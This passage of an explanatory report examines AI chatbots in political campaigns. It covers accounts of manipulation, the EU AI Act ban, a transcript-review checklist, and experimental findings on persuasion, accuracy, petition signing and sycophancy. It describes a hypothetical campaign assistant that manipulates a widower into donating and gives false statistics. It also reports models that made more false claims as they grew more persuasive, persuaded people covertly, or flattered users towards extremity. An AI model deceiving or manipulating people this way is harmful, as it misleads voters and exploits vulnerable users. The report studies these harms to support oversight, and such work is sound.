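The accounts so far concern one influencer and one target. Christiano is more interested in what happens when some citizens are much easier to manipulate than others. He argues that most people have little time for politics and depend on those around them for information. In his simplified model, employers learn about law and policy because their work requires it, and then learn more from one another. Employees in routine jobs, with no union and no say in how the workplace runs, learn much less. They are no less intelligent,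 and Christiano doesn't hold them responsible for knowing less, because people often can't tell what information they lack.

Wealthier people also pay for most political communication, and on average they want different things from poorer people, such as less redistribution. They therefore have more means of influencing people who are less protected against it. Christiano calls a process "objective manipulation" if it exploits flaws in the reasoning of people who aren't to blame for being vulnerable. Such a process can have a large effect even if it rarely works. A message that changes one decision in 1,000 will change 10,000 decisions among 10 million people.

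Some signs of manipulation are visible only when a reviewer compares transcripts. Suppose the Reyes assistant gave policy details to people who wrote like lawyers and emotional appeals to people who made spelling mistakes. Each conversation might look mild, yet the campaign would systematically give worse reasons to voters who already had less information. Benn and Lazar (2021) similarly argue in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that objections to automated influence are stronger when they concern social structures than when they concern single interactions.

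Christiano calls his argument "extremely speculative", and he wrote it before campaigns used language models in this way. It also risks being condescending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sarah Skwire's complaint that two economists seemed to call sales practices manipulative because they thought the customers' choices irrational. A critic could dismiss poorer voters' choices in the same way. To avoid this, a reviewer should compare what the assistant told different groups and ignore how they voted.

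### Would all political rhetoric count?

None of the three accounts treats every appeal to feeling as manipulation. If they did, the word would be useless for judging AI, because politicians have always appealed to fear, pride and hope. In Noggle's terms, the test is whether the feeling fits the facts. A candidate who makes an audience afraid that the local hospital will close is giving them an appropriate emotion if the hospital really may close. Graphic pictures of smokers' lungs aren't obviously manipulative either, even for viewers who learn nothing new from them.

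This objection is strongest against Klenk's account, because plenty of speechwriters care only about what works. He can reply that calling a speech manipulative doesn't by itself condemn it. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, since small manipulations smooth over awkward social moments. A more common view is that manipulation is presumed wrong, but that the presumption can fail, as it does for bluffing in games, or be outweighed by a more important aim, such as saving lives, though winning a State Senate seat is unlikely to be important enough.

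Defenders of political marketing also argue that every message has to frame its subject somehow, so a campaign might as well choose the frame that works best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an analogy. A man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

Some human rhetoric will rightly fail these tests too. A volunteer who sent the daughter the same message would be just as manipulative, although few volunteers would have a searchable record of what she had said.

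### Does consent or disclosure remove the wrong?

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a person who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded. Christiano considers politics, where people's interests partly overlap and partly conflict. He argues that persuasion is fully legitimate when the persuader acknowledges both the overlap and the conflict, and becomes manipulative when the persuader conceals the possible conflict. The Reyes campaign's notices largely meet Christiano's standard.

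However, a voter who continues after reading that the AI is designed to win her vote has consented to advocacy, but not to false statistics. The widower likewise never consented to a friendship that existed to raise money. The warning that the AI "can get facts wrong" gives the shopkeeper reason to be careful, but it doesn't entitle the campaign to leave a known error uncorrected.

Knowing about an influence does not always protect people from it. Klenk imagines an online marketing expert who is about to turn 30 and starts to see advertisements for baby products. She understands exactly how the targeting works, yet begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, she would count as coerced because she knows about the influence without assenting to it. That seems wrong, because nobody has taken away her options. The philosopher Allen Wood finds it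 "more appalling than reassuring" that advertising can manipulate people without deceiving them.

Specific consent can still excuse a tactic. If a supporter asks the assistant to nag her and make her feel guilty until she votes, she has chosen the method and can stop it. But the campaign mustn't manipulate her into consenting, since medical ethicists widely hold that manipulated consent is invalid. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. If so, a voter's insistence that the decision was her own doesn't show that the campaign treated her fairly.

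### The EU ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI practices since February 2, 2025. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if a practice meets every element of the definition. Suppose a European party ran the assistant that asked the widower for money, and the amount was €50.

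| Element | What it requires | The widower's €50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct | Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | Met |
| Technique | It is subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Probably met, if the party planned the friendship |
| Distortion | It has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour | Met, if the friendship is why he gives |
| Impairment | It appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision | Arguable |
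| Decision | The person decides something he otherwise would not have | Met, if he would not have given |
| Harm | It causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to him, someone else or a group | Very unlikely |

The word "purposefully" again raises the question of machine intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses a draft of the ban, reads the word as distinguishing a systematic pattern from chance, without requiring the system to plan as a human does. It also warns that covertness is a useful but sometimes unreliable sign of manipulation. The Act's preamble states that nobody has to have intended the harm.

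The harm threshold probably excludes most campaign persuasion. The preamble's main examples are important damage to physical or psychological health or to financial interests. If the assistant had talked the widower out of his savings, the ban might well apply. But a vote for a lawful candidate is hard to describe as significant harm to the voter, however the party won it. The daughter's guilt would count only if it caused her serious distress, and the shopkeeper's only harm is a mistaken belief about street lights.

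A regulator could argue that manipulating thousands of voters harms the electorate as a group, and the Act lists the protection of democracy among its purposes. This argument is stronger when an assistant tells an opponent's supporters the wrong election day, since they could miss their chance to vote. Few regulators are likely to try it against ordinary persuasion, because they would have to show that the technique changed people's decisions and that the change did significant harm, without treating one party's victory as the harm.

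The Act's rules for high-risk systems fit campaign assistants better. As passed in 2024, the Act classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but the July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For now, a European party can probably send the daughter's message without breaking the ban.

### Questions to put to a transcript

A reviewer can assess a complaint without first settling the definition of manipulation. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it matters more to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is objectionable. These questions start with the ones easiest to answer from documents.

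1. What did the operator want from this person, and did she know before it affected her? Compare the transcript with the system prompt and the notices. The widower's case fails here, because nobody told him about the fundraising.
2. Is everything the assistant stated or implied true, including what it said about itself? If not, find out whether the operator knew, or would have known after a reasonable check.
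3. Did the assistant leave out anything that made its true statements misleading? Look especially at what it said when the person asked about drawbacks.
4. Does each emotional appeal fit the facts in kind and strength? Fear of a hospital closure may pass, while guilt about family visits fails as a reason to vote.
5. How did the assistant use what the person had told it? It is fair to answer a worry. Reviving a private remark because it hurts is unfair.
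6. What happened when the person hesitated or said no? Repeated requests after a refusal are pressure, even if every statement in them is true.
7. Would the message still have worked if the assistant had explained why it chose those words? If the explanation would have spoiled the effect, the message probably relied on something other than reasons.
8. How often does this happen, and to whom? Search the other conversations for the same tactic, compare groups of voters, and check what the operator did once it knew.
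9. What did the person do as a result, and what did it cost her? A large loss makes the case more serious and may bring it under the EU ban, but a manipulative message is still manipulative if she ignored it.

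## Measuring how far a conversation changes views, and how true its claims are

Transcripts show how an assistant argues, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Reviewers also can't spot a plausible error, such as the burglary figure that the Reyes assistant gave the shopkeeper, without checking it. A reviewer therefore needs to measure how far the conversations move people's views and what share of the assistant's factual claims are false. Much of the evidence on both comes from four large research projects published in 2025 and 2026, all of which used survey experiments.

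### How a survey experiment works

Participants in a survey experiment first rate a candidate or a policy, typically from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each person to a chatbot that argues for one side or to a comparison, such as a chat about an unrelated subject. After the conversation, everyone rates the candidate or policy again on the same scale.

Researchers usually adjust the estimated treatment effect for participants' initial ratings, which makes it more precise because most of the variation in final ratings comes from what people already thought. Some contact participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains. They may also fact-check what the chatbot wrote.

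Each step involves a choice that can make a chatbot look more persuasive, or more truthful, than it would be in a campaign.

| Step | Choice that can flatter the chatbot |
| --- | --- |
| Recruitment | Paying volunteers who are willing to talk with a chatbot and read its replies |
| Opinion before | Picking a topic that few people have thought about, or leaving out people who already agree |
| Random assignment | Ignoring people who quit partway, if those who dislike the argument quit more often |
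| Comparison | Using a chatbot that argues for the other side instead of a neutral chat |
| Opinion after | Asking within minutes, or counting a small move across the midpoint as a conversion |
| Follow-up | Counting only the people who come back |
| Fact-check | Counting opinions and trivial facts as accurate claims |

The size of a measured effect depends on the comparison used, which is easy to overlook. Suppose people rate Dana Reyes at 50 on average after a neutral chat, 53 after talking with a bot that supports her and 47 after talking with one that opposes her. Each bot shifts the average rating by 3 points, so the gap between them is 6. Comparing the two bots is a sound way to show that the argument matters, because both groups have had a political conversation with an AI. But a reader who mistakes the gap for the effect of one campaign's bot will think that effect is about twice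 as large as it is.

Referees raise several of these problems in the *Nature* peer review file for one of the studies, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One notes that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. Another points out that a committed supporter can lower a rating from 100 to 98 without conceding anything that matters.

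However, participants in that study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Such warnings reduce persuasion, so a campaign that hid its aim might be more persuasive than the experiment suggests.

### How far people move

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on three national elections. They randomly assigned each participant to a bot that supported one of the two main candidates, and measured the participant's preference between the two on a 0–100 scale.

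| Election | Participants | Gap between the rival bots' groups (95% interval) | Average move towards each bot's candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2024: Harris and Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) | about 1.5, if the bots did equally well |
| Canada, 2025: Carney and Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6) | 4.6 and 5.2 |
| Poland, 2025: Trzaskowski and Nawrocki | 2,118 | 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2) | 5.2 and 5.2 |

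The Canadian and Polish effects are for participants whose bots could use any kind of argument. Other participants in those countries talked with more restricted bots. The American effect is much smaller, probably because nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Donald Trump.

People moved much further on a less familiar subject. Lin and colleagues also surveyed about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among those without extreme views, the groups assigned to the "yes" and "no" bots ended up 22.7 points apart. The "yes" bot moved strong opponents by 14.8 points compared with a control group, but the sample was only 99 people, so the interval is wide (6.0 to 23.7). The "no" bot moved strong supporters by 5.6 points.

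*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the four projects, also studied views on policies. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people's views by 11.8 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

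Some of those participants read a 200-word message written by AI instead of having a conversation. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the message alone moved people by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when the larger GPT-4.5 did. Conversation added 2.9 and 3.6 points respectively. The short message therefore produced about two thirds of the effect, and a vendor who credits the whole effect to conversation overstates the value of conversation.

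Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with real campaign advertising in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. One issue was whether immigrants in the country illegally should be allowed to pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. A video advert of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for this by 13.5 percentage points, and chatbot conversations raised it by 20.3 points on average. An advert raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 5.9 points, and the chatbots raised it by 13.6 points.

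The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page. Chen and colleagues had to estimate the advert's effect from an earlier study, reweighted to match the new participants. People also spent far more time with the chatbots, which wrote a median of 614 words per conversation. A campaign deciding how to spend its money would need the effect per dollar and per person reached, which this comparison doesn't give. The figures are also shares of people who agreed with a position, not average ratings, so a move from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" counts as much as a larger move to agreement.

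All these people had agreed to take part in a study and read what the chatbot wrote. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* suggests that everyday use can be very different.

### Opponents, supporters and votes

Vargiu and Nai note that the American bots were better at winning over opponents than at making supporters, who had less room to move, keener on their own candidate. But supporters did say they were more likely to vote after talking with their own candidate's bot. On a 0–100 scale of voting likelihood, Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump bot finished 2.2 points above those who talked with the pro-Harris bot. The equivalent gap for Harris supporters was 2.1 points.

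Most of this came from people who weren't already certain to vote. Among them, the gaps were 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters. Neither bot significantly changed how likely the other side's supporters were to vote.

Lin and colleagues found weaker evidence of this elsewhere. In Canada, the bots had no significant overall effect on how likely their candidates' supporters were to vote. In Poland, the bot for Trzaskowski raised his supporters' likelihood of voting by 4.4 points, but the bot for Nawrocki had no significant effect on Nawrocki's supporters.

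The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Americans were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris after talking with the pro-Harris bot than after talking with the pro-Trump bot, and 2.2 points more likely to choose Trump after talking with the pro-Trump bot than with the pro-Harris one. The corresponding gaps between rival bots were 8.4 and 9.8 points in Canada, and 9.5 and 6.3 points in the first round in Poland. Compared with their own earlier answers, Americans became 2.1 points more likely to choose Harris after talking with the pro-Harris bot and 1.4 points more likely to choose Trump after talking with the pro-Trump one.

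### What remains later

Lin and colleagues contacted participants again more than a month after the American conversations, and 16% did not return. They compared each person's shift from their original rating immediately after the conversation with their shift at follow-up. About 34% of the immediate change remained (95% interval 23% to 44%). If everyone who did not return had gone back to their original view, the figure would be 25%.

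A more direct method compares the two randomly assigned groups again at follow-up. The gap was then 26% of its original size, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Lin and colleagues argue that this method often misses a small remaining effect. In their simulations, it detected one 41% of the time, compared with 85% for tracking individual changes. But tracking individuals shows only a correlation, and it could count people who changed their minds for other reasons. The researchers think this unlikely, because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. The one-third figure is plausible, but less well supported than the immediate effect.

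Hackenburg and colleagues reached a similar figure for British policy opinions. After one month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

A longer follow-up found much smaller effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that 2,782 people rated their views again in September 2026, five to ten months after talking with an AI or a human persuader. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. If the effects of campaign conversations fade at a similar rate, a conversation in the last week before an election will matter far more than one held the previous winter.

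### What makes a system more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant.

| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's main training | 1.6 | 10.6 for leading models |
| Extra training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
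| Extra training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The gain from size is an average over all the models. Among those that companies had already trained for public use, size was not reliably linked to persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained the later one differently. A routine update could therefore make a campaign's assistant more persuasive without anyone at the campaign choosing that. The description of the system should include the exact model version and the date of each change.

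Extra training also made a small open model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Operators can run such models on their own computers, where the rules of the large AI companies don't apply.

Personal information added only 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than one point. In Poland, bots without participants' personal details did slightly worse than the others, but chance could easily explain the difference. The Zurich team's profiling of Reddit users made no detectable difference either. These results give a campaign little reason to buy or infer personal data for its assistant, and they weaken any claim that the benefits justify the intrusion. A chatbot without a profile can still respond to what someone has just written.

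In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised agreement by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. A Claude model ranked first and Grok last in both experiments. But the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are small compared with the uncertainty, and the ranking is a poor guide to the models that vendors use a year later.

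Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that when an operator combines the most effective methods, conversations move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. The claims made in these conversations were less accurate.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policies by text with either an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

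| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The experimenters gave the human side considerable help. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap between them and the AI but did not close it. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as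 large as the AI's average.

The AI had a large advantage in speed and length, writing 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

This slower AI is the better comparison for a texting campaign, since few voters would welcome 294 words on their phone. Keeping messages short may not make an assistant harmless, because this AI was still as persuasive as coached debating champions and could talk with a thousand people at once.

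The comparison may also understate how persuasive people can be. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, which may have slowed them. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so a neighbour talking face to face might do better.

In a further experiment, participants talked with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The AI persuaded more people to give something, and its donors also gave more on average.

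This is better evidence than a rating, because people gave up real money. But the most anyone could give was a pound they had just received, and most people already think well of children's charities. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. A campaign can't infer from the result how much its assistant would raise from a supporter's own bank account.

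### Does the number of claims explain it?

The leading explanation for these changes in attitude is information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. An AI can include several statistics and examples in each reply, while a person typing under time pressure manages one or two.

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned eight styles of argument and found that the styles that produced more claims also tended to persuade more. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of movement in people's views. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across the experimental conditions. The facts-and-evidence style persuaded more than storytelling, appeals to moral values, or first drawing out the other person's views.

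Lin and colleagues tested the idea by telling some bots to avoid facts. The gap between rival bots fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the Polish bot promoting Nawrocki moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent. In the United States, conversations about policy moved people more than conversations about personality. The researchers' estimates imply a gap between rival bots of about 3.8 points on policy and 1.9 on personality.

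The contest with human persuaders also supports this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slower version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and humans.

However, slowing the AI down changed the length and speed of its replies as well as the number of claims, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of them. If only the number of claims mattered, the slower AI should have beaten the coached debaters, but the two tied. The slower AI made about 12 claims per conversation, while the reported gains from coaching imply that the debaters made fewer than five. Coaching had also raised the debaters' claims by about half without a significant gain in persuasion.

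The main contrary evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to use facts and evidence and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. A separate analysis of 4,790 conversations found that bots that cited more sources and numbers were not more persuasive. Chen and colleagues also suggest that Lin and colleagues' ban on facts may have made the bots worse at conversation in general, which would make facts look more valuable than they are.

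That analysis shows only a correlation, and it uses a rating of how prominently a bot cites evidence, not a count of its claims. Still, the instruction was randomly assigned, so its effect on GPT-5 is hard to dismiss. Information density is a good explanation of why AI beats people at text debates about policy, but it predicts less reliably which model or instruction will persuade most.

Nobody yet knows why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. This last possibility matters for judging manipulation, because a campaign that used many statistics to create that impression would be relying on the number of claims rather than the reasons they give.

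### How many claims were false

Hackenburg and colleagues used one AI model to pick out 466,769 factual claims and another, with access to web search, to score each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. The second model scored 81% of the claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also scored a sample of 198 messages, and their scores agreed closely with the model's (a correlation of 0.84). But a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimated error rate is right. If the model scored every claim ten points too high, the correlation would be the same and some false claims would count as accurate.

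Accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was the most persuasive standard model, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the August 2024 version's. When it was instructed to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. Extra training for persuasion lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 percentage points.

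In the most persuasive conversations, the AI made 22.1 claims on average, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, or between six and seven per conversation. In an average conversation, it made 5.6 claims, and 16.0% were inaccurate, or about one.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. More likely, models that try to supply many facts run out of solid ones and then make false claims. An operator could therefore forbid false claims without necessarily losing votes.

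Voters are unlikely to catch the errors, so a campaign can't rely on complaints to find its assistant's mistakes. In the contest with human persuaders, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes AIs as "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying", though these measurements can't show the intent that "lying" implies.

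Lin and colleagues found that bots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than bots for left-leaning ones. This held across countries and language models, even though the bots had instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the cause is an imbalance in what the models learned. For instance, the pro-Trump texts in their training data may have contained more errors.

The size of the gap depends on how the checker treats opinion. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an AI checker scored a pro-Trump passage about school choice at 20 out of 100, partly because it contained subjective interpretations. It gave a pro-Harris passage about climate policy 44, with points taken off because the plans came from her 2020 campaign. One of the *Nature* referees asked whether a statement that Trump handled the pandemic effectively is a factual claim. Anyone comparing two parties'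 assistants should first remove opinions and, as far as the content allows, hide from the checkers which side each claim supports.

### Checking a campaign's claims

A reviewer can measure an assistant's error rate in five steps.

1. Get every message the assistant sent during a fixed period, directly from the vendor's log. Conversations that the campaign has chosen are no substitute.
2. Extract the claims by splitting the messages into single statements that evidence could show to be true or false. "Reyes cares about families" is not one. "Burglaries fell 40% after Reyes got street lights installed" contains two, one about burglaries and one about who got the lights installed.
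3. Draw a random sample from the full list of claims.
4. Have two people check each claim separately against original sources, such as police figures or voting records. They should agree beforehand on what counts as false, and record claims they can't verify as a category of their own.
5. Report the error rate with its confidence interval, and list the errors by seriousness.

Suppose the Reyes assistant made 6,000 claims in its 1,000 conversations, about six in each, which is close to the British average. A reviewer samples 200. The checkers find that 170 are accurate, 24 are false and 6 are impossible to verify. The error rate is 24 out of 200, or 12%, with a standard error of

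√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

The 95% interval for the share of false claims is 12% plus or minus 4.5 points, or 7.5% to 16.5%. Of all 6,000 claims, probably between 450 and 990 are false. If the six unverifiable claims were also false, the rate would be 15%.

The sample doesn't show that the campaign's 12% rate of false claims is better than the 16% in Hackenburg and colleagues' average conversation, because the interval includes 16%. The share of voters who received false information may also differ from 12%. If errors are spread evenly and each conversation contains six claims, the chance that all six are true is 0.88⁶, or 46%, so more than half of the conversations would contain at least one false claim. The share would be lower if the errors were concentrated in a few long conversations.

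Checking ten claims in each of 20 conversations also gives 200 claims and saves time, but the result is less certain because errors within a conversation tend to go together. An assistant that gets the rent policy wrong, for example, may repeat the mistake in every reply. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same conversation, the uncertainty rises from 4.5 points to about 7.5.

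An AI checker can help with the volume if people check its work. Suppose one goes through all 6,000 claims and flags 15% as false. The reviewer then draws 100 flagged and 100 unflagged claims at random, and human checkers find that 70 of the flagged claims and 4 of the unflagged ones are false. The estimated error rate is

0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.04 ≈ 0.139, or about 14%.

Flagged claims make up half the sample but only 15% of the total, so the share of sampled claims that are false (74 of 200, or 37%) is far too high an estimate for all claims.

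The assistant's one-sided answer to the renter would pass this check, because the check doesn't cover omissions. Finding them requires the separate reading of transcripts described in the section on manipulation.

A sample of 200 can also miss rare mistakes that do serious harm. If none of the sampled claims gives a wrong polling place or election date, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1.5% (roughly 3 divided by 200, at 95% confidence), or 90 of the 6,000 claims. Each of those errors might keep someone from voting. The reviewer should search the whole log for messages about when, where and how to vote, and check every one.

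## Measuring what a conversation does to existing supporters

Average opinion change is a poor measure of what a conversation does to supporters. Someone who rates Dana Reyes at 90 out of 100 can raise that rating by at most 10 points, and in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, supporters had little room to become more favourable to their candidate. But many people who favour a candidate never vote, donate or sign anything, so a conversation may change what they do more than it changes their opinion. It may also make them more certain of their views or more hostile to the other side. A reviewer has to measure actions, certainty and hostility separately.

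### Petitions and donations

The largest test of AI's effect on political action is by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. They randomly assigned each person one of eight causes, such as electoral reform, child poverty or tree protection. Each cause had a real petition run by a real organisation.

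About four in five participants then had a text conversation with an AI model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The others talked with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive the organisation's emails. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

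| Effect of the persuasive conversation | First experiment (8,000 responses) | Second experiment (9,950 responses) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Chose the petition's sponsor over another charity | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 points, or 8 pence | Not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money, out of 100 | +2.3 | Not measured |

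The evidence for an effect on clicks is weak, because the result loses statistical significance without the child poverty petition. The evidence for an effect on signing is much stronger. In the second experiment, the same conversations raised support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations, so measuring opinions alone would have made the conversations seem fairly ineffective.

The researchers found no evidence that the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight styles of appeal in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few points, the standard formula gives wide 95% intervals, roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The correlations also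 compare versions of the AI, not individuals, and a person who changed their mind may well have been more likely to sign.

People's reports of what they learned give better evidence that opinion and action respond to different things. Versions from which people said they learned more also changed attitudes more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but they did not produce more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16). In the second experiment, the style that relied on facts about the issue changed attitudes the most and raised signing the least, though still by 16.2 points.

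Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues then compared people who already supported their petition with everyone else. Effects on behaviour were concentrated among prior supporters, and effects on attitudes among non-supporters. This analysis was exploratory (the researchers had not committed to it before seeing the data), so it needs repeating. The pattern is plausible, though, because an opponent has to change their mind before signing, while a supporter may only need to be asked. A check suggested that the pattern wasn't just a result of supporters already being near the top of the attitude scale.

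A campaign assistant that changes no minds may still change who votes, gives and volunteers. If a vendor tells a regulator that its system doesn't persuade anyone, the regulator should ask for counts of donations, signatures and volunteer shifts among supporters randomly assigned a conversation and among those assigned none.

The experiments have several limits. The researchers paid people to take part and asked them to sign immediately after the conversation. The actions took little effort, and the money participants donated came from the study. None of the petitions was for a candidate, and nobody measured voting. The experiments also had no group that read a written appeal instead. In the earlier British research on policy opinions, a 200-word message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, so a plain request might have produced many of these signatures too.

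### Turnout and volunteering

No published randomised study appears to have measured whether talking with a large language model changes recorded turnout or how much people volunteer. Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran an experiment on BallotBot, a chatbot that answers questions about ballot measures. The chatbot improved voters' knowledge, but the researchers measured turnout by asking people whether they had voted.

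The Resistbot trial used official records to measure turnout. The 1.8-point rise it found came from a simple reminder, not a persuasive conversation, and the users had already chosen to use a political chatbot. Mann notes that Resistbot's own unpublished experiments in 2018 found smaller increases. Resistbot supplied the data and paid him less than $2,500 to analyse it, but had no right to review or block the paper.

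Other automated contact has had small effects. Ordinary text messages raised turnout in the 2018 US midterms by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. Kling and Stratmann (2022), in *Large-Scale Evidence for the Effectiveness of Partisan GOTV Robo Calls*, found that automated calls in the 2014 midterms added three votes per 1,000 people called, though most published research on such calls finds little or no effect. Face-to-face canvassing has generally raised turnout more, according to Northeastern Global News' *Text messages get out the vote* (2026). Only a trial can show whether an AI that replies to supporters' questions has effects closer to a canvasser's or a robocall's.

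Such a trial would need roughly 12,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.8-point rise in turnout, if about half of them would vote anyway. Few campaigns have that many conversations, so the evidence will probably have to come from a vendor or a party that pools data from several campaigns.

### Assistants that agree

Researchers call an AI sycophantic if it agrees with users even when agreement isn't warranted. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested such systems in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People also preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose them when they could. They considered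 the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

The researchers found that people enjoyed the agreeable chatbots because of the validation, but became more extreme and certain because of the one-sided facts. A campaign assistant could therefore make supporters more extreme and certain without flattering them, if it gave them only the facts that favour its candidate.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how one-sided evidence can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose a Reyes supporter thinks there is a 60% chance that rent caps help tenants overall. She believes that if they do, 70% of cities with caps will show good results, and if they don't, 40% will. The assistant tells her about three cities with good results. If she treats them as a random sample, her odds become

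(0.60 / 0.40) × (0.70 / 0.40)³ ≈ 8.0,

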